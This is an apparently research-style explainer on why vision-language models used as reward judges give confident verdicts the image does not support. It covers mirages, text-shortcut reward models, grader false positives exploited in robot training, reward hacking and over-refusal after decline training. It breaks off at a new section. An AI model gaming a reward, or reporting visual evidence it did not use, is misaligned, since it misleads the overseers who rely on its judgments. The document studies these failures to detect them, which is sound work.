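# Detecting Ungrounded Outputs in Vision-Language Models Used for Reward Training

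## How vision-language models supply rewards, and how likelihood is computed

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that accepts images or video frames as well as text, and produces text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read documents and answer questions about pictures. Researchers also use them in reinforcement learning, which trains an AI system by trial and error. The VLM evaluates what the system did, and its evaluation becomes the reward, the number that training aims to increase.

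The system in training is the policy. Training searches for the policy π with the highest expected reward,

$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The designers' actual goal enters this expression only through $r_t$. In robotics people have usually supplied $r_t$ themselves, by programming success conditions for each task or by watching episodes and labelling them, and both are slow. A VLM can take on any task that fits in a sentence. It can also write a confident verdict that the image did not determine, and in the extreme case (a mirage) describe a picture that nobody supplied. Engineers who want to catch such verdicts have a cheap number at hand: the probability that the model assigned to its own words. What that number can reveal depends on where it comes from.

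### From pixels to token probabilities

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the three parts of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, a typical current VLM. A vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches and computes a vector, a list of numbers, for each. A small network called the merger compresses every 2×2 block of these vectors into one visual token, which has the same length as the vectors that represent pieces of text. A large language model then processes the visual tokens together with the text. For video, a text timestamp precedes each group of frames.

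*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 divides an 896×896-pixel image into a 64×64 grid of patches, producing 4,096 vectors, and then averages these down to 256 visual tokens. Each token covers a square of 56 pixels a side, so a detail as small as the gap between a robot's gripper and a handle may be lost in the averaging.

After this the picture has no special status. In the Qwen 2.5 VL models, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains, the patch vectors simply go into the language model's context like the vector of any other token. The model computes a score $z_w$ for every token w in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

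$$p(y_t = w \mid v, q, y_{<t}) = \frac{\exp(z_w)}{\sum_{w'}\exp(z_{w'})}.$$

Here v is the image, q the question or instruction, and $y_{<t}$ the tokens written so far. The model selects a token, appends it and repeats. The softmax returns a complete distribution whatever the visual tokens contain, even if there are none, so this computation does not guarantee that the output depends on v.

### Three roles in reward training

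An early test of the idea came from Google DeepMind. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, used CLIP, a model that writes no text but turns an image and a sentence into two vectors whose similarity measures how well they match. Given the current screen o and a goal l, such as lifting a certain object, they compared the goal with a set of alternatives l′:

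$$p = \frac{\exp(f(o)\cdot g(l)/\tau)}{\sum_{l'}\exp(f(o)\cdot g(l')/\tau)}, \qquad r = 1 \text{ if } p > \beta, \text{ otherwise } 0,$$

where f and g are the image and text encoders, the temperature τ sets how sharply p favours the best match, and β is a threshold. Agents in a simulated house and on an emulated Android phone trained on this reward alone, while the researchers logged true success separately. True success rose with the CLIP reward, though a gap between them persisted, and larger CLIP models produced better agents.

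The team also checked for reward hacking, which means getting a high score from the reward model without doing what its designers wanted the score to measure. They looked for cases where the true reward fell while the CLIP reward kept rising. They found none within their training budget, but they don't know whether longer training would have produced any.

By November 2026, the field had grown to the 114 methods covered in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The paper groups them by what they estimate: whether the task succeeded, how far along it is, which of two executions is better, how much time or future reward remains, or several of these. VLMs have three different roles in such methods and in the training of chat models that accept images.

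The most direct is to score an outcome. In *RoboReward*, by Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), a VLM reads a video of a robot and an instruction and returns a grade from 1 (no change relevant to the goal) to 5 (every requirement met). Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, skip the written grade. They show the model a video up to time t, state that it shows a robot completing the instruction, and take as reward the log-probability that the model's next word is "True":

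$$r_t = \log p(\text{True} \mid \text{video up to } t, \text{ instruction}).$$

The likelihood is then itself the reward, so the reward fails whenever the likelihood does not depend on the video. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the TOPReward score had a rank correlation of 0.942 with time on successful episodes, compared with 0.316 for an earlier method that asked the same model to write progress numbers. A score that rose steadily with time and ignored the video would reach a perfect 1, so this result is weaker than it looks. Liang and colleagues found that, on their own set of real-robot videos, TOPReward's final score identified the most complete of several attempts less often than chance.

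A VLM can also label which of two outputs is better, and a separate reward model then learns from many such labels. The usual training rule is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, write the loss for an image v, a query q, a preferred answer $a^+$ and a rejected answer $a^-$ as

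$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(v,q,a^+) - r(v,q,a^-)\big)\big], \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The loss is 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, 0.69 if the two answers tie, and 2.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points lower. The loss treats every label as correct, so if the labelling VLM preferred an answer because of a hallucinated detail, training raises the score of answers with that detail. To build r, Li and colleagues take a VLM and replace the layer that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a single number. Such a reward model can't compute likelihoods, so a likelihood check on its data requires another model.

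Vision-language models also write the data on which reward models train. The preference dataset POVID, for instance, pairs standard answers with copies into which its makers injected hallucinations, statements that the image contradicts or does not support. Lee and colleagues needed examples of failure because robot datasets contain mostly successes. They had GPT-5 mini describe a successful video in detail, then use that description to plan other commands that the same video would satisfy only partly or not at all. A text-only model then wrote the commands. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became an example of failing to "clean the pot on the stove". The text-only model never saw the video, so an object that GPT-5 mini invented could end up in a command and affect its score. GPT-5 mini also checked the examples afterwards, and people verified only the test set, 2,831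 of about 54,000 examples.

None of the 27 evaluators that Liang and colleagues tested can indicate that the evidence is insufficient. When the camera view showed none of the task, most of the evaluators that compare two frames at a time still indicated progress.

### One task, from video to policy update

Lee and colleagues also trained a real robot arm with VLM rewards, on tasks including "Pull the drawer out". Each round of training ran as follows.

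1. The policy moves the arm for at most 70 steps while a camera records.
2. The VLM receives the video and the instruction and returns a grade from 1 to 5.
3. The grade becomes the reward for the whole episode.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm, DSRL, updates the robot's behaviour. The underlying policy produces movements by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, and DSRL learns which starting points lead to high grades.

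An ungrounded verdict enters at step 2, and no later step uses the video. In one episode the drawer stayed shut, but Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5, a false positive reward, so DSRL received the same number as it would have for an open drawer. When the researchers asked the model to describe the same video, it wrote that the gripper had closed around the handle and dragged the box.

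The source of the rewards made a large difference. Before training, the policy opened the drawer in 10% of trials. After training, it succeeded in 90% with a human giving the rewards, 80% with Lee and colleagues' own reward model and 45% with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. On a harder task, moving a toy monkey onto a towel, success started at 5% and reached 75% with the human, 50% with Lee and colleagues' model and 10% with Gemini. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, but the simulation results were consistent with them. In simulation, a reward model's accuracy on held-out episodes correlated at 0.83 with the success of the policy it trained.

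### Likelihood, perplexity and entropy

The likelihood of a text is the probability the model assigns to the whole of it. For a VLM the conditions include the image and the question, as *HARMONY* (2025) sets out, and the probability of T tokens is the product of the probabilities of each:

$$p(y \mid v, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid v, q, y_{<t}), \qquad \log p(y \mid v, q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid v, q, y_{<t}).$$

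Suppose a VLM describes the drawer video with the caption "The robot opened the drawer", that each word is one token, and that the model gave the words these (invented) probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Negative natural log |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.6 | 0.511 |
| robot | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| opened | 0.4 | 0.916 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| drawer | 0.8 | 0.223 |

The likelihood is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.0864, and the log-likelihood is −2.449. A caption twice as long with the same word-by-word probabilities would have a likelihood of only 0.0075, although the model found it no more surprising. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) gives this shrinkage as the reason for taking a geometric mean, which amounts to dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens:

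$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{1}{T}\log p(y \mid v, q) = \frac{-2.449}{5} = -0.490.$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the same quantity with its sign reversed:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp(-\bar{\ell}) = e^{0.490} \approx 1.63.$$

A perplexity of 1.63 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 1.63 equally likely tokens. Low perplexity means that the model predicted the text well. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) instead uses "perplexity" for the average before exponentiation, which is 0.490 in the example. The two versions always rank texts in the same order, so the difference matters only when someone compares raw values or thresholds across papers.

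These averages can hide a low probability on the most important word. The claim about the task depends entirely on "opened," which is also the least probable token, but the four easily predicted words raise the average.

Token entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability at a given step, over all the words it could have written:

$$H_t = -\sum_{w} p(w \mid v, q, y_{<t}) \log p(w \mid v, q, y_{<t}).$$

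Averaging $H_t$ over the caption gives one number for the text. The table does not contain enough information to compute it, because entropy depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other tokens. If the remaining 0.6 at the "opened" step all went to "touched", the entropy at that step would be 0.67. If sixty different verbs shared it equally, the entropy would be 3.13, but the likelihood of the caption would be the same. Commercial interfaces often return only the 20 most probable tokens at each step. In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) therefore compute entropy from only those 20, and they found that using the whole vocabulary changed little.

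### True, grounded, confident and calibrated

A statement about an image is true if it matches what the image shows, and grounded if the image determined it. Suppose a VLM is shown a photograph of a red fire engine and asked its colour. If it answers "red" but would have given the same answer for a yellow fire engine, or without a photograph, the answer is true but ungrounded. It comes from the language prior, which is what the model would expect from the text alone. An answer can also be grounded but false, as when a model misreads a blurred 3 as an 8.

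Confidence is the probability the model assigns to its answer, computed without access to the correct answer. Calibration compares confidence with accuracy over many answers. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A common measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. Calibration does not establish grounding either. If nine in ten fire engines in a collection are red, a model that always answers "red" with 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated on that collection without using the images.

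A detector instead needs a score that ranks bad outputs above good ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random bad output as more suspect than a random good one, so guessing gets 50%. The model that always answers "red" with 90% confidence also gets exactly 50%, because its confidence never varies. A score can also rank outputs well but be poorly calibrated. Semantic entropy measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers differ. In tests of a small Llama language model, *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports an AUROC of 77% for semantic entropy and 58% for mean token entropy, but semantic entropy had a much larger calibration error, 45% against 25%.

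AUROC can fall below 50%. In Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's tests on text-only maths problems, perplexity scored 33% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B on school-level questions, meaning that wrong answers tended to look more predictable than right ones. The sum of negative log-probabilities scored 79% on the same answers. This sum is the average used in perplexity multiplied by the number of tokens, so much of its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones must have come from length.

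An AUROC also depends on what the detector has to distinguish. In *VLM-UQBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report an AUROC of 0.80 for perplexity on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, but the task was to separate questions about blurred or badly lit photographs from questions about clear ones. When they altered images and questions to induce hallucinations, changes in perplexity and similar scores tracked the resulting errors only weakly.

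## Why the models describe confidently what the image does not show

A VLM's language prior comes from the language model that developers usually start with, which has already learned from a very large amount of text. Developers then train the model on images, questions and answers to predict the right answers. The more the images improve its predictions, the more it learns to use them, but the improvement is often very small.

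### How little the training loss depends on the image

The usual training loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct answer. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, use it to compare two ideal models. One predicts the answer A as well as possible from the question Q and the image V. The other ignores the image and predicts as well as possible from the question alone. Their average losses differ by

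$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} - \mathcal{L}^{*} = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q).$$

H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the answer. The conditional mutual information on the right is how much the image reduces the uncertainty left after reading the question. Training can gain at most this much by making the model use the image.

In the fire engine example, nine in ten engines are red. If the rest are yellow and every question asks for the colour, a model that always gives "red" a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325. A model that reads the colours perfectly has a loss of 0, so using the photographs reduces the loss by 0.325. The reduction would be 0.056 if 99 in 100 engines were red, and 2.08 if engines came in eight equally common colours. Longer answers spread the reduction over more words. In a twenty-word caption where only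 the colour depends on the photograph, 0.325 comes to 0.016 per word.

The loss still favours the model that uses the image, as long as the image carries any information, but the advantage may be too small to matter much in practice. Ahmed and colleagues also argue that the language part already predicts well when training starts, which leaves only a weak error signal to teach the vision part. The formula doesn't prove this second claim, and nobody has measured the mutual information for a real training set. Their own questions, which cover ten domains from chest X-rays to scanned documents and video frames, give a rough indication. At least one of five commercially hosted models answered 46% of them correctly without the image. Adding the image raised accuracy by 1 percentage point in one domain and by 77 in another.

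A second gap in the training concerns missing images. Every ordinary training example pairs a question with the picture it is about. Whatever the model would write if the picture were absent, or if it were the wrong picture, the loss stays the same, and so no update corrects it. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model then behaves as if it were averaging over the pictures that usually accompany such a question:

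$$p(a \mid q, \varnothing) = \int p(a \mid q, v)\, \hat{p}(v \mid q)\, dv,$$

where ∅ stands for the missing image and $\hat{p}(v \mid q)$ is how probable the training data make each image v, given the question q. If nearly all the X-rays that came with the question "Which fracture is this?" showed a fracture, the model names a common fracture. This is an assumption about how models generalise. The loss would be equally compatible with a model that declined to answer. But the assumption has a consequence that researchers can check. People mostly photograph and ask about things that are noteworthy, so the images that models invent should be noteworthy too.

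### Answers about images that nobody supplied

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models describe an image that isn't there. Its benchmark, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories that include medicine, biology, geography, art and reading text. The models received the questions without any images. GPT-5 then judged the responses, and a response counted as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty.

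All the leading models the researchers tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added a common evaluation instruction telling the model to base its statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models. An engineer could easily include such an instruction in a VLM judge's prompt as a precaution.

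The responses were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, and counted ninety-eight people in a crowd. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, and each gave anatomical details that fit its answer.

To see what the models tend to invent, the team asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from a chest X-ray, a brain scan, a heart trace, a tissue slide and a photograph of a mole, 200 times for each. "Normal" was among the most frequent answers, but diseases together outnumbered it, and heart attack, melanoma and carcinoma were among the most common. This fits the idea that models fill in noteworthy images, although Ahmed and colleagues already knew of the result when they proposed it. The prompts also falsely stated that one image was attached, which makes a mirage more likely. Models noticed missing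 images more often in the companies' own chat interfaces than through the programming interfaces, but no longer did so once the researchers added the same false statement.

Models answer many questions correctly without the image. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images. Without them, the models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was highest on the medical ones.

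A ratio like this gives credit for lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions a coin gets half right. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, correct for this by subtracting the accuracy of random choice, c, from both numbers:

$$\rho = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}.$$

For a small Qwen2.5-VL on BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception, accuracy without images was 83% of accuracy with them, or 27% after correcting for chance. The correction changes the Mirage results less. On MedXpertQA-MM, which has 2,000 medical questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 answered 65.5% correctly with images and 43.9% without, a raw ratio of 67%. Subtracting 20 points for chance from both scores lowers the ratio to 52%, so without the images the model kept about half of its advantage over random guessing.

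Asadi and colleagues also fine-tuned a text-only model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions it outperformed every frontier model they compared it with, and it beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations that cited visual findings, some of them indistinguishable from the reference explanations. The model had trained on the benchmark's style of question and the radiologists had not, so its higher score doesn't show that it knew more radiology. The wording of the questions and options was enough to predict many answers. A reward model that learns from text with similar regularities could learn the same kind of shortcut.

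To correct benchmarks, the team deletes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions from each of three benchmarks. On the remaining questions in MicroVQA, which covers microscope images, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. That is below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The filter itself must explain part of the drop, because deleting every question whose text suggests the right answer leaves many whose text suggests a wrong one.

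### What happened when the model was told to guess

If a model without an image simply chose the most probable answer given the text, telling it that the image is missing should change little. Asadi and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-5.1 questions from three benchmarks without their images. In one condition they didn't mention the missing image. In the other they told the model that the image had been removed and that it should take its best guess. Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks when the model was told to guess. In MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, accuracy was higher without that instruction in 23 subjects, higher with it in 5, and equal in 2.

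The researchers take this as a sign that the models operate in two modes. On their account, a model told that the image is missing reasons cautiously from the visible content of the question, while a model that has not been told proceeds as if it had the image and draws on patterns in the benchmark that it otherwise leaves unused. Benchmark makers often look for questions that text alone can answer by asking a model to guess. Whether or not the researchers' account is right, this test will miss some of those questions.

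The experiment does not prove that two modes exist, let alone that the model forms something like a picture. It used only one model. The added instruction mentioned the missing image, but it also told the model to guess from its knowledge and give a written reason. This made the prompt less like the benchmark's usual format, and that format may itself help a model recall patterns. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose when the prompt merely named the benchmark. Asadi and colleagues describe their account of the mechanism as an inference that still needs testing.

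In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism in the models' internal activations. They compared each model's answers with and without the image. They labelled the answer given with the image as mirage-like if the two answers agreed and were worded similarly, and as not mirage-like if the model, without the image, said it couldn't answer. They rephrased each question four times and found pairs of nearly identical questions about the same image that received opposite labels. They then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict the label from the activations recorded with the image present.

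On radiology questions, the probe was right 75% of the time for Ovis2.5, a 2-billion-parameter model, and 72% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and a classifier that used only the words of the responses got 62% and 59%, respectively. The models therefore seem to carry some internal trace of the behaviour even when they have the image, which matters because a reward pipeline normally supplies one.

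Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. The model either ignores the visual tokens and answers from the text, or builds a false visual representation and answers from that. Their main evidence is how much the question raises the log-probability of the correct answer, compared with a prompt containing only "What is the answer?" For Ovis2.5, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro but −0.41 on the radiology questions, where mirage-like answers were nevertheless common. They reason that the model must have been using an invented image on the radiology questions, since the text did not lead to the right answer.

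A simpler possible explanation is that the text leads the model to a wrong answer, which it gives both with and without the image. That would also produce a mirage-like label and a low score on the measure, even if the model had not invented an image. Ben-Levi and colleagues call their division a hypothesis and their evidence correlational.

### Higher scores without more use of the image

Reinforcement learning could in principle correct the problem, because it rewards answers that the model itself produces. In the common method, the model writes several answers to a question, a program compares each with the known correct answer, and training makes the better ones more probable. But a correct answer earns the same reward whether it came from the image or from the text. *SIVA-RL* (2026) describes this as a shared limitation of such methods, since the reward on the final answer does not directly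 show whether the model used the relevant visual evidence.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) compares a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with a version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on PMC-VQA, a set of questions about medical images. Each model answered 400 medical questions from four benchmarks three times: with the right image, with a plain grey one, and with one swapped in from another question. After the training, average accuracy with the right image rose from 56.5% to 58.8%, but the share of answers that changed when the image was swapped fell from 48.2% to 39.8%.

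The results on PMC-VQA itself show most clearly what the training did.

| Model | Right image | Grey image | Another question's image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50% | 29% | 25% |
| After reinforcement learning | 57% | 48% | 44% |

Training raised the model's accuracy by 7 points with the right image and by 19 points with the wrong one, so most of what it learned from that training must have been about the questions rather than the images.

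Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so the individual figures are rough. The overall gain in accuracy is about nine questions out of 400. Results also varied across benchmarks. On one radiology benchmark, the trained model changed its answer less often when given the wrong image, but its accuracy fell more from the swap than it had before training. On a benchmark of pathology slides, none of the models did significantly better with the right image than with a random one, so those results provide little evidence about whether training weakened the model's reliance on the image.

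Zafar and colleagues also counted responses that described visual details the question hadn't mentioned. The answer stayed the same after the swap in 61% of these responses from the trained model, compared with 54.5% from the original. They call these claims hallucinated, which is too strong, because two different scans can both show a normal liver, and a model that reads both correctly would give the same answer twice.

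Ye and colleagues found that vision-language models can improve at geometry problems without seeing the diagrams during training, though they still need the diagrams to do well when tested. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on problems with diagrams, and trained copies of it on the same problems with every diagram replaced by a grey canvas. On tests with real diagrams, ordinary training raised accuracy from 17.5% to 41.3%, a gain of 23.8 points. Training on grey canvases raised it by 12.5 points, about half as much. For a 7-billion-parameter model, grey-canvas training produced 78% of the gain from ordinary training. When the researchers removed the diagrams at test time, neither kind of training helped much.

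Longer training could make the problem worse. Ye and colleagues built pairs of coordinate plots that share a question but differ in the position of one point, which changes the correct answer. They gave credit only when a model answered both plots correctly, so a model that ignored the image could not earn any. In two runs of 400 steps on the geometry problems, with real diagrams throughout, benchmark accuracy rose from 17.5% to about 44%, while accuracy on the pairs fell from 45.5% to about 41%. The decline isn't inevitable, since ordinary training of the larger model raised accuracy on the pairs by 3.5 points.

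### Training that does teach a model to look

The same researchers then changed the training questions but kept the reward the same. They generated plots with labelled points and asked, for example, for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. The question doesn't name the point, so the model has to find it first. They paired each plot with another that had the same question and, in most pairs, a different answer. Without the plots, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 0.3% of the training questions correctly.

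After 100 steps, accuracy on new plots with 20 points rose from 42.5% to 87.5%, although the training plots had only 8 or 12 points. When Ye and colleagues replaced the test plots with grey canvases, accuracy fell to zero. When they trained on grey canvases, the model gained essentially nothing in any of four runs. On the geometry problems, by contrast, training without images had recovered at least half of the gain.

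Another version kept the same plots and reward but added a caption from which the model could work out the answer, so it could earn the reward without using the plots. The model again earned nearly full marks in training. When tested on plots alone after 30 steps, it had improved by 12 points, compared with 32 for models trained without captions.

The mutual information from the start of this section helps to explain the contrast. There it applied to a different loss, but how much the image adds once the model has the question also matters here. The image often added little for the medical questions, but nearly everything for the plots. Ye and colleagues also require that the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails on a question, because it can't learn from a reward that never varies.

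Their results come from simple synthetic plots, and they leave natural photographs to future work. Training a model for 30 steps only on plots also lowered its score on ordinary visual questions from 50.9% to 41.9%. Training on a mixture of one third plots and two thirds ordinary questions avoided this drop and kept over 80% of the gain.

### Why a model guesses when it is unsure

A model that can't read an image could say so, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual way of grading discourages models from admitting uncertainty. Under binary grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0. If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and admitting uncertainty earns none, so guessing is better however small p is. Of ten popular benchmarks they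 examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Their argument is about language models in general, but the reward for correct answers in the experiments above has the same form.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and scoring a correct answer 1 point, "I don't know" 0, and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, the expected score from answering is p − 9(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 0.9.

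This would discourage answers in which the model has low confidence, but it has high confidence in many ungrounded answers. In the fire engine example, a model that never uses the photographs is right nine times in ten. With a threshold of 0.8, it should answer "red" every time, and its score would be positive. A strong language prior can make wrong answers, and therefore penalties, rare even if the model ignores the image.

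### Training a model to decline

TIDE, a training method from Ahmed and colleagues, makes the right response depend on the image. In the first stage, the model receives a question with the correct image and several wrong ones, and training adjusts the link between the vision encoder and the language model so that the correct image matches the question best. In the second stage, each question appears four times: with its own image, a black image, a wrong image from the same domain (such as another chest X-ray), and a wrong image from a different domain. The model learns to answer in the first case and decline in the other three.

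They applied this to ten models in 15 training runs. Before training, the models answered as if the image supported the question in 45–88% of the cases where it didn't. After training, the rate was 3–18%. The true rates are probably lower, because an AI judge produced these figures and a comparison with human labels showed that it overcounted these answers.

The team retrained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on different subsets of the training examples to find out which ones matter. The middle columns of the table show the mirage rate for each kind of unsuitable image. The last column shows the share of suitable images for which the model wrongly declined to answer.

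| Training examples | Black image | Wrong image, same domain | Wrong image, other domain | Wrongly declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72% | 37% | 25% | 2% |
| Correct images only | 100% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Correct and black images | 0% | 92% | 92% | 0% |
| Correct images, with some unanswerable questions | 91% | 72% | 69% | 0.4% |
| All four kinds | 0% | 17% | 1% | 22% |

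Further training on correct images alone, the usual way to fine-tune a VLM, raised the overall mirage rate from 45% to 96%. Training a model to decline unanswerable questions didn't teach it to decline unsuitable images, and training it to decline black images didn't teach it to decline wrong ones. These results are good evidence that missing training examples cause much of the problem.

The evidence that the small gap in the loss causes mirages is weaker. Training this model on the first stage alone, which teaches it to tell relevant images from irrelevant ones, raised its mirage rate from 45% to 73%. Ahmed and colleagues also proved that a related contrast would make ignoring the image a losing strategy, but when they trained a model with it, the mirage rate barely changed. A model can apparently distinguish the images and still answer about the wrong one.

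Wrong images from the same domain remained the hardest in all 15 runs. A robot's reward model faces a similar difficulty, since videos of a closed drawer and an open one may share the room, the arm and almost every pixel. The models also became too cautious, to varying degrees. Across four runs that differed only in their random seed, Qwen2.5-VL wrongly declined between 3.5% and 25% of suitable images, and one run of InternVL3 declined 44%. In one run, adjusting the probability of declining after training cut wrongful refusals from 29% to 10%, while the mirage rate was still only about 10%.

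## How ungrounded verdicts enter the reward and are exploited

When a model answers a benchmark question without using the image, the benchmark score is misleading. In reward training, the same fault also affects the policy, which learns whatever behaviour earns reward. This can happen in two ways. A reward model can learn from its preference data to judge the wording of an answer and largely neglect the image. Or a VLM that grades a robot's video can report a success that did not occur, and training then reinforces the behaviour that led to the report.

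### Reward models that judge by the text

Li and colleagues trained separate reward models on three preference datasets, all of which contain questions about images and requests for captions. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V rated the answers. In RLHF-V, people corrected a model's mistakes, and the corrected answer is the preferred one. The third dataset, POVID, contains injected hallucinations. Every reward model started from InternVL2, a VLM with 8 billion parameters. They then measured how often each reward model scored the preferred answer higher, on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on pairs from the other two.

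| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

Reward models averaged 91.4% accuracy on the dataset they were trained on and 68.1% on the others, where guessing would get 50%. The model trained on POVID made no mistakes on POVID but did slightly worse than guessing on RLHF-V. The amount of training data explains little of this gap. Cutting VLFeedback from 79,000 instructions to 3,000 lowered accuracy on the other two datasets only from 79.3% to 78.8%.

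Reward models trained with images lost an average of 2.8 points on their own datasets when tested without images. Models trained and tested without images scored only 1.2 points below those trained and tested with them. A model can therefore nearly always identify the preferred answer from the text of the two answers, so a high score on held-out pairs from the same dataset is no evidence that a reward model checks the image. This doesn't prove that the model ignores an image when it has one, since the image and the text could both support the same answer.

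Pairs on which the text points the wrong way are more informative. To find them, Li and colleagues trained a text-only copy of each reward model on the same data, and used it to split the test pairs from the other datasets into those it judged correctly and those it got wrong. Their measure, Shortcut-Failure Degradation (SFD), is the difference in the ordinary reward model's accuracy between the two groups:

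$$\text{SFD} = \text{Acc}(\text{text-only copy right}) - \text{Acc}(\text{text-only copy wrong}).$$

SFD averaged 39.5 points and ranged from 14.2 to 57.5, so a reward model with access to the images tended to fail on the same pairs as a copy without them. Some of this overlap would exist even without text shortcuts, because the two models share their starting weights and training data, and some pairs are hard for any model. SFD therefore probably overstates how much text shortcuts contribute to the failures.

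Length is one such shortcut. The preferred answer was the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs but only 31.5% of POVID pairs, so a preference for long answers helps on RLHF-V and hurts on POVID. But when the researchers balanced the lengths, the text-only models lost little accuracy, so these models must also have learned subtler patterns. In POVID, the injected hallucinations often add details irrelevant to the question. The reward models learned to associate such details with bad answers, which doesn't require using the image. When the researchers lightly edited both answers in one example, the ordinary reward model and the text-only copy both preferred the wrong one.

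Such a reward can make a policy's answers worse even when it is used only to choose among them, without any training. Li and colleagues generated 64 answers to each question with InternVL2, selected the one that a reward model scored highest, and had GPT-4o grade it. On MM-Vet, a general test of visual questions, unselected answers scored 43.4, and selection by the RLHF-V reward model lowered this to 39.9. The POVID reward model lowered the score on LLaVA-Bench from 73.3 to 69.6. Selection improved the grades in six of the nine combinations of reward model and benchmark, so the reward models had learned something useful alongside the shortcuts.

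### Giving more weight to pairs that the text cannot settle

Li and colleagues' remedy trains an ordinary reward model and a text-only one side by side. For each pair, let $\mathcal{L}$ be the ordinary model's Bradley–Terry loss and $\mathcal{L}_t$ the text-only model's. The ordinary model's loss is then multiplied by the weight

$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}_t}.$$

If both models score the preferred answer 2 points above the rejected one, each has a loss of 0.13 and the weight is 0.5. If the text-only model instead scores it 2 points below, that model's loss is 2.13 and the weight rises to 0.94. If only the ordinary model scores it 2 points below, the weight falls to 0.06, so training almost ignores pairs that the ordinary model gets wrong but the text-only model gets right. The text-only model is not used after training.

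Average accuracy on the other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on a model's own dataset fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Smaller versions of InternVL2 gained less, 6.4 points with 2 billion parameters and 6.8 with 4 billion. In the test with 64 answers, selecting answers with the reweighted models gave better results than no selection in all nine combinations.

The method can only emphasise pairs that the data contain. A text-only model got 99.5% of held-out POVID pairs right, which leaves very few that require the image. The method also treats every label as correct. If GPT-4V preferred an answer because of a detail it had hallucinated, the weighting cannot distinguish that pair from one that can be judged correctly by looking closely at the image.

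### A judge that has to describe the images first

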